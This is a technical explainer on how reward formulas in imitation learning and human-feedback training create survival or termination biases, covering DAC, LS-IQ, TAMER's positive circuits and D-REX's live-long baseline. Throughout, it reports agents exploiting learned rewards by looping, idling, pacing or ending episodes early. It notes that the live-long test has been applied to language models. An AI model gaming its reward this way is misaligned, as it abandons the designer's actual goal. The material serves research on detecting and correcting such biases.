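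Further training of the discriminator helps, but very slowly, because the goal step becomes rarer in the agent's data the more the agent loops. If the agent makes $n$ loops per episode, the same counting gives $D_g = (n+1)/(n+2)$ and $r_g = \ln(n+2)$, while $r_1$ stays at $\ln 2$. Finishing becomes better than one more loop only when $r_g$ exceeds 34.5, which takes about $10^{15}$ loops per episode. A perfect copy of the expert isn't stable either. With $n = 0$ both rewards are $\ln 2$, and adding a loop increases the return for any $\gamma$ above 0.62.

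### Ending early to avoid a penalty

The negative and neutral rewards both fix this example because they punish the step back heavily. But they work poorly in tasks such as Hopper, where the expert's skill is keeping the episode going. Kostrikov and colleagues report that the negative reward makes agents collapse there, and that agents trained with the neutral reward often end episodes early too.

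The neutral reward has no bias at first, when the discriminator can't yet tell the learner from the expert. But a beginner's stumbling looks nothing like an expert's hopping, so the discriminator soon learns to distinguish them, and nearly every step gets a negative reward. The learner can then avoid further negative rewards by falling over, which ends the episode.

Suppose the discriminator gives an agent early in training $D = 0.1$ at every step, which makes the neutral reward −2.20. If the agent falls after 10 steps, its return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about −21. If it later learns to stay up for 1,000 steps and raises $D$ to 0.4, each step still earns −0.41 and the return is about −41, almost twice as bad even though the imitation is much better. To beat the early fall, the agent would have to get $D$ to about 0.45 over the whole run, and the return gives it no incentive to make the smaller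 improvements needed to get there.

So the looping arm and the falling hopper have the same fault in their training. In both cases, the program assigns a value of zero to the time after the episode ends, and that value came from neither the expert nor the discriminator.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), corrects the bias by learning that number as well. It adds an indicator coordinate to every state, set to 0 in ordinary states. The absorbing state has 1 in this coordinate and 0 in all the others. When an episode reaches a genuine end, DAC redirects the last step into the absorbing state and adds a step from the absorbing state to itself. It does this to both the expert's recordings and the agent's.

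The discriminator now sees absorbing steps among its examples and scores them like any others. Write $r_{\text{last}}$ for the reward of the step that ends the episode and $r_{\text{abs}}$ for the learned reward of the absorbing state. Without the correction, the return from that last step is just $r_{\text{last}}$. With it, the return becomes

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^3\, r_{\text{abs}} + \dots$$

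In the three-state task, suppose that the agent has copied the expert and every $D$ is 1/2, including the one for the absorbing state. The expert's path now receives a reward of 0.693 at every step forever, for a discounted return of 69.3. A loop inserts one zero into this sequence and lowers the return to 68.6. The agent still collects positive reward for each step on the expert's path, but it now also collects reward after the episode ends, so delaying the end lowers the return.

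The learned reward also depends on how long episodes last. If the expert's episodes have 20 steps, adding the extra step makes one in 21 of the expert's examples an absorbing step. For an agent whose episodes last 200 steps, the share is one in 201, so the best discriminator outputs 0.91 for the absorbing state. For an agent whose episodes last 5 steps, the share is one in six, and the output falls to 0.22. Under the neutral reward, the first agent would receive 2.26 per step in the absorbing state, while the second would receive −1.25. Orsini and colleagues accordingly describe the technique as encouraging episodes of similar length to the demonstrations.

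The discounted sum of the endless absorbing rewards has a closed form, $\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$, so a program could add this sum to the last step's reward. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it much less stable, but didn't say why. A likely reason is the multiplier, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The discriminator changes throughout training, and a change of 0.1 in its reward for the absorbing state immediately moves the value of ending the episode by about 10. The version they kept treats the absorbing state as one more state whose value the agent estimates through many small updates, which smooths out such jumps.

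They tested the correction on the simulated Kuka arm with the three blocks. In one task the arm had to reach a given block, and in the other it had to push one block up against another. For both they had 600 human demonstrations, which included the hesitations and detours of a person steering a robot by hand. With the positive reward and no special treatment of the absorbing state, the agent failed completely, while DAC learned both tasks quickly.

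Kostrikov and colleagues attribute this to their handling of the absorbing state. That is probably right, but their listing of the DAC algorithm uses the neutral reward, so the successful and failed agents may also have had different reward formulas. They also tested the AIRL discriminator with and without learned absorbing-state rewards, and concluded that the neutral formula needs them too, to keep agents from ending episodes early.

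### When an episode can end in more than one way

Jena and colleagues argue that a change of formula is enough. They imagine an oracle discriminator that knows the expert's action in every state. Under the positive formula it gives a reward $R$ for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect $R$, or alternate for ever between wrong and right actions without arriving:

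$$0 + \gamma R + 0 + \gamma^3 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Looping pays when $\gamma \ge 1-\gamma^2$, which means $\gamma \ge 0.618$, the same threshold as for a perfect copy in the three-state task. Under the neutral formula the oracle gives $-R$ for a wrong action, and the loop earns

$$-R + \gamma R - \gamma^2 R + \dots = -\frac{R}{1+\gamma}.$$

This is below $R$ for every discount factor, so finishing earns more. Ending the episode with a wrong action also earns less, because the last step earns $-R$ instead of the $R$ that the expert's last step would earn.

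The argument about loops is convincing. The argument about early termination depends much more on the oracle, which gives a reward of $+R$ for a correct action from the start of training. A real discriminator gives negative rewards almost everywhere to a policy early in training, as in the hopping example, and zero reward to a policy that copies the expert perfectly.

Their objection to DAC is more troublesome. DAC has a single absorbing state, which an agent enters whether it reaches the goal or steps into lava. If every $D$ is 1/2, most of the return of 69.3 comes from after the episode ends, however it ends. Stepping into lava instead of going to the goal would lose the reward for one step, about one per cent of the total, and errors in the agent's estimates can easily hide a difference that small.

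Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. The others also have bad endings: opening a door of the wrong colour, opening the blue door before the red one, or touching lava. A trained agent supplied 1,000 demonstrations of about ten steps each. These are the success rates:

| Task | Positive reward | Negative reward | DAC | Neutral reward |
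|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| DistShift (lava) | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

The positive reward clearly failed, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. DAC's 0.26 in GoToDoor is about what an agent would score by opening any door regardless of colour, since the room has four doors and only the red one counts. The DAC agent seems to have learned that episodes should end, but not that they should end at the red door.

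The evidence for the neutral reward over the negative one is weaker. Each figure comes from 60 test episodes from three training runs, so the gap in GoToDoor is two or three episodes. The DAC agents also used a reimplementation that learns only from fresh experience, whereas the original reuses stored experience. They learned slowly even in DoorKey, where confusion between endings can't be the cause. None of the five tasks rewards staying alive for its own sake, so the experiments didn't test the neutral reward in the situation where Kostrikov and colleagues had found it inadequate.

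### Walking robots and the choice of formula

Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, supplied that situation. The study compares eight reward formulas on six standard control tasks, mostly simulated robots that walk or run. The results below are for GAIL with five expert demonstrations, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level:

| Task | Can bad behaviour end the episode? | Positive reward | Neutral reward | Negative reward |
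|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought and that the opposite bias is much more common, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. In the two tasks with a fixed horizon, the formula makes no difference, as expected from the mathematics of a reward offset. In the other four, the episode ends early if the robot falls or gets into a bad posture, so a reward for lasting longer encourages the right behavior. Survival bias is harmful where success ends the episode quickly, as with the Kuka arm, and none of the six tasks works that way.

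Another of Wang's formulas shows that a survival bonus can be too large even for a walking robot. The reward $e^D$ never falls below 1, even for behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's. It scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and about zero on Ant. Using $D$ itself as the reward, which falls to zero for such behaviour, did as well as the original positive formula. Wang suspects that the guaranteed reward of 1 harms early training.

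The learning algorithm matters too. In BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3, which learns from stored experience, so any bias in the formula evidently doesn't determine the outcome alone.

Orsini and colleagues could separate the effect of the reward formula from that of absorbing-state handling. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while randomly varying over fifty design choices. For each choice they compared the 95th percentile of performance, roughly what a researcher could expect after trying 13 random settings of everything else. In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better. On these tasks, the positive reward did much better than the other formulas without absorbing-state handling, but this advantage disappeared when the handling was added.

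This is the best evidence on the question, because if the positive formula had won by conveying more about the expert, it should have kept its lead when the agent also received a learned reward after the episode ended. Orsini and colleagues infer that the reward's bias had driven much of the learning, more than imitation of the expert had. They call an explicit absorbing state crucial when episodes vary in length. Wang's comparison doesn't use one, so it mainly measures how well each formula's built-in offset suits the task.

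Once the absorbing state was in place, the neutral reward did best with demonstrations from trained agents, and the positive reward did best with human ones. Survival bias can't explain the second result, because the human data came from two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, in which the agent's episodes always last 200 steps. The people could stop whenever they thought they had finished, so the agent could not match their behaviour exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the positive reward does better here because it corresponds to a measure of mismatch that has an upper limit, while the measure behind the neutral reward can become infinite if the agent visits a single state that the expert never visits. They don't claim more than that from only two tasks, but they warn that most of the field tests its methods on demonstrations from trained agents.

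### Fixed rewards and deliberate shifts

Some later methods have no separate discriminator, and the same bias has turned up in them. IQ-Learn, from 2021, learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after an action, directly from the demonstrations. The reward is then implicit, as the difference between the value of acting now and the discounted value of the next state:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

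When $s'$ ends the episode, IQ-Learn sets $V(s')$ to zero. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) show in *LS-IQ* that, with the penalty on large rewards that IQ-Learn uses in practice, training pulls the implicit reward towards one fixed number on the expert's steps and another on the agent's (+1 and −1 in the simplest setting). An absorbing state in the agent's data should then also earn −1 per step, which makes it worth −100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Setting its value to zero instead makes falling look like a way to avoid further negative rewards.

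LS-IQ uses the closed form $r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$, which was unstable in DAC. It is stable here because $r_{\text{abs}}$ is a known constant rather than the output of a network that keeps changing. LS-IQ also clips its value estimates to the range that these constants allow.

Al-Hafez and colleagues tried both treatments on a small task in which a point has to reach a green area in the middle of a square, and entering a red area ends the episode. The expert never enters the red area. The agent reached the goal consistently with the corrected value but not with IQ-Learn's zero. Standard IQ-Learn also did badly on Hopper, Walker2d and Atlas (a simulated humanoid), where a fall ends the episode. Al-Hafez and colleagues hypothesize that the same bias is the cause. LS-IQ did better on these tasks, but it changes several things at once, and fixing the target values for the expert's steps also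 made a large difference. *RAPID* (2025) has since used LS-IQ, including its handling of absorbing states, to train a planner for fast drones that navigate by camera.

Other designers choose the bias that suits their task instead of trying to remove it. For walking robots they use a positive offset, and *HuMBLE* adds its survival term partly to keep the total reward above zero. Scherer and colleagues use a negative offset for robot arms. They improve a large pretrained robot model, pi-0.5, with a reward that compares an action's probability under a copy of the demonstrator with its probability under random choice. In familiar states, demonstrated actions get a positive reward and other actions get a negative one, while actions in unfamiliar states get about zero. In theory this is a shaped version of the true reward, with the same best policy. But in tasks that end on success, the arm could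 still collect more reward by delaying, so they subtract the largest reward found in the demonstrations and clip any remaining positive values to zero.

When every reward is negative, the arm gets a higher return by finishing sooner. The success rate rose from 14 to 92 per cent on a simulated threading task, but only from 22 to 27 per cent on a long assembly task. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the shift to negative rewards contributed. The shift is safe in these simulated tasks because only success leads to the absorbing state. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the arm could avoid further negative rewards by dropping it, as the delivery van could by driving into the sheep.

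## Positive human feedback and agents that avoid the goal

In adversarial imitation learning, the formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward can create a survival bonus. When a person rates the agent's moves as it makes them, the bonus can come from the person's ratings, because most people who train an agent praise it more than they punish it. An agent that adds up these ratings over time can then earn more by staying in the episode than by reaching the goal.

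### TAMER and the next rating

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework for teaching an agent through live ratings. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance with one of two keys. People take a moment to react, so when steps follow each other quickly the program divides each signal among the last few. It fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the rating for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

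$$a = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat H(s,a).$$

This rule ignores all later ratings, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and Stone justify it by pointing out that an attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects and approve it straight away. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and the algorithm has to work out which action that was.

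A standard reinforcement learning algorithm would treat $\hat H$ as a reward and maximise its discounted sum. If the action leads to state $s'$, the rule becomes

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\, \big[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $V(s')$ is the largest discounted sum of predicted ratings the agent can collect from $s'$ onwards, and is zero if the episode ends there. Suppose a trainer rates every action half a point too kindly. Under TAMER's rule this makes no difference, because the half point is the same for every action. Under the second rule it is a survival bonus of 0.5 per step.

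The second rule is still desirable because an agent that looks only at the next rating has to learn from the trainer what to do in every situation. If the agent looked further ahead, a trainer could in principle reward it for reaching the goal and let it find the route, perhaps a better one than the trainer knew.

### How generous trainers are

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, collected evidence that people give more positive than negative feedback. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 69.8 per cent of ratings were positive. Sixteen of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative ratings even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone also reexamined two TAMER experiments, in which 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 taught one to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these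 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers were positive on balance even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

These 46 people were teaching agents that considered only the next rating, so their generous ratings did no harm and they had no reason to rate more strictly.

### Positive circuits

In many tasks an agent can return to a state it has already visited, for instance by walking in a circle. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit if the trainer's ratings along it add up to more than zero. An agent that doesn't discount future reward can collect unlimited reward from a positive circuit, so it never goes to the goal, however highly the trainer would rate reaching it. The same can happen when a fitted advantage is used as a reward.

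Discounting makes the loop's value finite but it can still be large. If a circuit averages 0.5 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, its value is about

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.5 = 50.$$

By the threshold formula for a reward offset, the step onto the goal would have to earn a reward of nearly 50 to make reaching the goal as rewarding as avoiding it. Each key press counted as 1 in these experiments, so the trainer would have to press the key about fifty times for that one step.

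Knox and Stone tested the argument on the car, which has to rock back and forth between two slopes to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. They froze the reward models fitted to the 19 trainers' ratings and trained new agents on each at 15 discount factors $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 attempts, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did.

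These agents were learning, since with every model the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. At $\gamma = 1$ the agents drove well at first, then abruptly got worse as they learned more about where the reward was. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

However, the ratings came from people who had been teaching a short-sighted agent. These trainers never saw their agent start going round in circles, which might have led them to stop praising it. For the test to be fair, trainers have to see the behaviour their ratings produce.

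### Training a far-sighted agent live

For that test, Knox and Stone used a maze of 30 squares in which the shortest route to the goal takes 19 steps. Online workers watched a robot take a step about every 0.8 seconds and rated it with two keys, worth +1 and −1. The program, VI-TAMER, updated the reward model as ratings arrived and recalculated the value of every square about forty times per step, so the robot's behaviour was close to the best possible for the ratings so far. Each of 42 workers trained the robot with one of five discount factors until it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

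Success fell as the discount factor rose. Significantly more robots reached the goal all five times at $\gamma = 0$ than at $\gamma = 1$ ($p = 0.0006$), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. The trainers adapted their feedback. All ten gave positive feedback on balance at $\gamma = 0$, but most gave negative feedback on balance at 0.99 and 1. One trainer at 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to reward and that only the punishment key worked.

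Knox and Stone searched the 42 final reward models for loops and found at least one positive circuit, a loop whose total reward is positive, in 35 of them. Half of the trainers whose feedback was negative on balance had also created one. A trainer can punish the robot often and still leave such a loop, and an agent that plans well will find it.

At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any that did, although each group had only seven to ten people. The positive-circuits argument predicts this pattern, which would be odd if more praise simply meant better behaviour.

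### Discounting heavily or making the task continue

One remedy is to go back to a low discount factor. Most other researchers who trained agents on human ratings had already used values between 0.7 and 0.9, although values below 0.9 are rare with programmed rewards. One team used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a rating one second ahead counted for only 13 per cent of its full value. Knox and Stone were the first to point out the pattern, and their experiments give a reason for it. The drawback of a low discount factor is that the trainer has to supervise every step.

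Making every rating negative would also remove positive circuits. Knox and Stone reject this approach because it assumes that every ending is good, which is false in tasks like the delivery van's. According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), removing positive feedback may also leave the agent with too little information to learn complex tasks.

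They tested a remedy that turns the task into a continuing one. When the robot reaches the goal, it returns to the start and keeps collecting ratings, instead of the episode ending there. Because the task never ends, adding a constant to every rating no longer affects which policy is best.

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away from it, with $\gamma = 0.99$. These are the returns in a maze like this one:

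| | Task ends at the goal | Task continues from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 19-step route | 17.4 | 100 |
| Step forwards and back for ever | 50 | 50 |

The ratings are the same in both columns. When the task ends at the goal, pacing earns nearly three times as much reward as finishing, because finishing gives up all future praise. When the task continues after the goal, the robot that finishes gets praise at every step, while the pacing robot gets it at every other step. Each pacing loop still earns a positive net reward, but finishing now earns more.

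Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment this way with 107 trainers. Robots now succeeded at similar rates across all discount factors below 1, and those at 0.99 were the most likely to reach the goal all five times. At discount factors of 0.9 and below, trainers whose feedback was more positive had more successful robots. At higher values, there was no significant relation.

Of the 19 robots successfully trained at $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 could also find the goal from all ten squares off the shortest path. When Knox and Stone blocked that path, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with only one of 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and none at lower values. The discount factor may not explain the whole difference, because robots trained at different discount factors may have explored different parts of the maze.

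### When the agent updates mainly nearby states

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every square because there are only 30. In a larger task, an agent must focus on states it can soon reach, as most reinforcement learning algorithms do. So Knox and Stone tried a version that plans by simulating 40-step paths from the robot's current position, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the task still continuing. The robot took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 93 when every square was updated.

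They suspect that positive ratings are again the cause. The program starts with an estimated value of zero for every square. When ratings are mostly positive, each update raises the estimate for squares near the robot, while distant squares stay at zero. The robot keeps returning to familiar squares and never gets near the goal, so the trainer can't praise it there. Maps of the estimated values fit this explanation, since many distant squares had never been updated. Adding a constant to every rating therefore still matters here, because it changes how familiar squares compare with those still at zero.

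Starting from an estimate of the average rating instead of zero might help, though Knox and Stone did not test this. They warn against starting much higher, because the robot would then explore everywhere and appear to ignore its trainer.

With local updates, continuing the task after the goal no longer gave a clear advantage in the maze. Among robots that had completed a perfect run early on, 7 of 9 later relapsed when the task ended at the goal, compared with 4 of 11 when it continued. This difference could be due to chance. In the car task, whose learner also updates mainly nearby states, continuing the task saved about 153 steps per attempt at $\gamma = 0.99$, but performance was still poor with $\gamma$ above 0.9.

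A last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Robots with full updates in the continuing task again did best. When the task ended at the goal or the pit, robots with local updates reached the goal ten times more often than robots with full updates. Knox and Stone suggest that local updates, which make for a weaker planner, were less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, improving the planner without correcting the reward would make the robot worse at its task.

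### Ratings in later studies

Later studies have also found positive circuits, but their evidence on how positive people's feedback is overall is more mixed. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. Each person rated every possible move on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The researchers added up the ratings around a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of 1.20.

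Seventeen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Making the task continue would help less with ratings like the second group's, because if both directions get the same praise, pacing up and down the path earns as much reward as going to the house.

When people taught a single dog over eight simulated days, their praise for correct steps declined but stayed positive. On the last day, the dog walked the loop, and 24 of 37 people still gave it a positive total reward. The average total across all 37 was 0.67. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to tell the learner which actions are correct, and don't expect it to accumulate them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reached the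 same conclusion in a larger set of experiments, including some in which people taught real learning algorithms.

The sign of a rating also depends on what the trainer expects. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed people a virtual dog beginning a detour around some forbidden squares. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of the detour an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight through those squares, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route. A program therefore can't correct for positivity by estimating a fixed amount once and subtracting it.

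MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people rate an action by how much better it is than the learner's current behaviour, which is its advantage under the current policy rather than the optimal one. As the learner adopts a good action, that action's advantage shrinks to zero, which would explain why praise declines. Their algorithm, COACH, uses each rating to make recent actions more or less likely instead of adding the ratings up as rewards.

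*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 14 people again gave mostly positive ratings, although half of the prepared recordings showed clear failures. The average ratio of positive to negative ratings was 2.65 for a robot with a cute face and 1.71 for one with a plainer face, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into punishment when a trainer seems too generous. The program judges this by comparing the ratings with a reward from the environment, which a designer who relies on human ratings usually lacks.

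## Testing whether a learned reward contains more than survival

In a variable-horizon task, an agent trained on a learned reward can perform well even if the reward captured nothing about the task, because the rule for ending episodes already contains information about what the designer wants. In CartPole, a standard test task, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far. In MountainCar, the hill-climbing task that Knox and Stone used, the episode ends when the car reaches the top. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, warns that an algorithm can solve either task by learning "a single bit", the sign of the reward.

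Any positive constant reward will train an agent to balance the pole in CartPole, because longer episodes then earn more. In MountainCar, where reaching the hilltop ends the episode, any negative constant will train an agent to drive there.

The reward can even be badly wrong about individual steps. Suppose it gives 1 per step to a policy that balances the pole forever, and 2 per step to a policy that lets it fall after 50 steps, which ends the episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, balancing returns 100 and falling returns 79, so the agent learns to balance even though the reward ranks the steps the wrong way round. The same reward would be useless in most real tasks, which don't stop when something goes wrong.

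### An untrained discriminator on Hopper

An agent in Hopper reached about a third of the expert's score from the positive formula's survival bonus alone. Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator so that it output 0.5 for every state and action, and gave the agent no demonstrations. The agent scored about 1,000, more than behavioural cloning did with demonstrations. The comparison is a little unfair to cloning, because the researchers kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, and they note that cloning does much better with complete ones.

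The figure of 1,000 is suggestive. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give Hopper's true reward as

$$r = 1 + \text{forward speed} - 0.001\,\lVert \tau \rVert^2$$

for each step upright, where $\tau$ is the torque the robot applies. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that simply stood still would score close to 1,000. The agent with the frozen discriminator may have learned little more than that, although a robot that hopped forward and fell sooner could get the same score.

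The experiment gives a baseline for Hopper, where a method that uses the positive formula has to score well above 1,000 before any of its score can be attributed to the demonstrations. But the experiment can't show what a trained discriminator has learned, since training changes the reward at every step. The baseline also depends on the formula, since the neutral reward would be zero at every step.

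### One point per step in Atari games

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) reports a similar check on a reward learned from rankings. Its method, D-REX, trains a player to imitate a few mediocre demonstrations of a game, then makes it act at random more and more often. The player gets worse as this noise increases, so D-REX can rank recordings of its play by noise level without asking a person. It fits a reward model to these rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula and trains a new agent on the model's scores.

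For the Atari games, the researchers first passed these scores through the logistic function, which makes them all positive. They worried that this alone might explain the results, because staying alive helps in most Atari games. So they trained another agent in the same way with a reward of +1 for every step, a baseline they call "live-long". These are the game scores:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Live-long | Behavioural cloning |
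|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 | 1,268.6 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 | 29.8 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | 8.6 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 | 1,013.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 | 530 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 | 426.5 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, the live-long agent beat the best demonstration without having seen any demonstrations. The paper's main result for D-REX is that it beats the demonstrator, but in these three games that is weak evidence that the learned reward contains more than survival. The more relevant comparison is with live-long, which D-REX also beat, but by a smaller margin.

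Live-long, a reward of +1 per step, failed completely in Enduro, a racing game, and Seaquest, a submarine game. Brown and colleagues explain that in either game a player can do nothing for arbitrarily long without ending the episode. An idle agent therefore earns as much reward as a skilled one.

Pong is the only game where live-long scored higher than D-REX, probably because a match ends when one side has enough points. An agent rewarded for survival can prolong the match by returning the ball, which keeps the opponent from scoring, but it gains nothing by winning, since that also ends the match. Both agents lost on average and did worse than the cloned player, so the result mostly reflects how poor the D-REX reward was in this game. The gap of 4.2 points is also less than half the standard deviation of D-REX's scores, which was 9.8.

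In early versions of D-REX, the learned reward often gave the agent a small positive amount just for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing, ranked below all the others. They acknowledge that this builds some knowledge of the games into the reward. Live-long lacks this knowledge, so some of D-REX's advantage in Enduro and Seaquest, the two games where live-long failed, may come from these four recordings.

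A reward that beats live-long can still overvalue survival. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) describes a method that infers a distribution of plausible rewards instead of a single one. In Seaquest, the average of these rewards greatly overestimated a policy that does nothing, although the pessimistic end of the distribution gave it a low return. In Beam Rider, an agent trained with an earlier version of the method alternated between pressing left and right, which held its ship between two enemy firing lanes and kept it alive for a very long time.

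The final version of the reward correctly predicted that this trick was worse than ordinary play. However, the researchers compared the first 2,000 steps of each policy, and a constant per-step offset cancels when the lengths are equal. The comparison therefore shows that the reward rates the play itself more accurately, but not that an agent would no longer gain by prolonging the game. Researchers have also run the live-long test on language models, using a reward for length alone.

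### Retesting with a fixed horizon

Another test is to make every episode the same length and retrain the agent. The agent then can't learn anything from a constant reward, so if it still does well, the reward must distinguish good states from bad ones.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether an agent could learn from people's comparisons alone. They found that termination conditions supplied extra information even when the agent couldn't see the reward, so they removed variable-length episodes. In simulated robot tasks, they replaced termination with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about. In Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of episodes from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode even though the game still restarted. With these changes, they write,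 "human feedback provides its only guidance about what it ought to do".

When the feedback came from a program instead of people, a penalty replaced each episode's end in every game except Pong. A Pong match can end in a win, so penalizing its end would be misleading.

A drop in performance after the conversion is harder to interpret. The learned reward may contain little more than survival, or the fixed horizon may have slowed training. Variable horizons speed up training by ending episodes once the outcome is settled, for example when a robot is lying on the floor. With a fixed horizon, the agent may spend much of its time in such states. Training for longer, or training a control agent on the true reward with the same fixed horizon, can help separate the two explanations.

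Converting episodes to a fixed length can also introduce a bias. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who force a fixed horizon to explain how their method affects which policies are optimal. Suppose an agent reaches its goal after 20 steps and the program has to fill 80 more, with a learned reward of about 0.5 per step. If the program holds the agent at the goal and gives it zero reward, the agent gives up about 40 points by finishing early, so it again has an incentive to keep the episode going. If the reward model also scores the 80 steps at the goal, that loss can disappear. If the program returns the agent to the start, it creates a continuing task like Knox and Stone's maze. The best policy can differ among these three versions even though they all last 100 steps.

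Even a clean conversion hides any reward offset, so a reward with a large survival bonus may pass the test and then fail in a task where reaching the goal ends the episode.

### Shifting the reward by a constant

A researcher can test for such an offset by adding a constant to the learned reward, training a new agent on it and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. With a fixed horizon, the behaviour shouldn't change unless the shift disrupts the training algorithm, as in the cyber-defence experiment with PPO. With a variable horizon, the size of the shift needed to change the behaviour gives some idea of how much the agent was relying on the reward's sign.

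Two hypothetical reward models for CartPole both train an agent to balance. Model A gives 0.7 to every step, while model B gives 0.7 when the pole is upright and 0 when it is falling. Subtracting 0.75 from model A's reward leaves −0.05 at every step, so the agent lets the pole fall as soon as it can. The same subtraction leaves model B's reward at −0.05 when the pole is upright and −0.75 when it is falling. If the pole takes ten steps to fall, dropping it gives a discounted return of about −7.2 at $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with −5 for balancing forever, so the agent trained on model B keeps balancing.

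If the researcher subtracts 0.8 instead, the total reward is −10 for balancing and about −7.6 for dropping the pole, so the second agent drops it too. Model B does contain information about the pole, but a large enough shift overwhelms it, as it would the true reward. A change in behaviour at one arbitrary shift therefore doesn't prove that a reward lacks information about the task. The range of constants over which the behaviour stays the same is more informative, when reported relative to how much the model's scores vary between good and bad steps.

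*DERAIL* applies the idea to learning algorithms instead of finished rewards. Its two EarlyTerm tasks share a three-state environment in which the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to the third and end the episode. The true reward is +1 per step in one task and −1 per step in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward long episodes does well on the first task and badly on the second, and a bias toward short episodes has the opposite effect. Doing well on both shows only that the algorithm can recover one bit, the sign of the reward, from its data.

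### Correcting the bias or removing the leak

Researchers disagree about what to do once they find such a bias. Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for absorbing states, while Jena and colleagues use a neutral reward formula. Both methods are meant to spare the designer from choosing the reward's sign.

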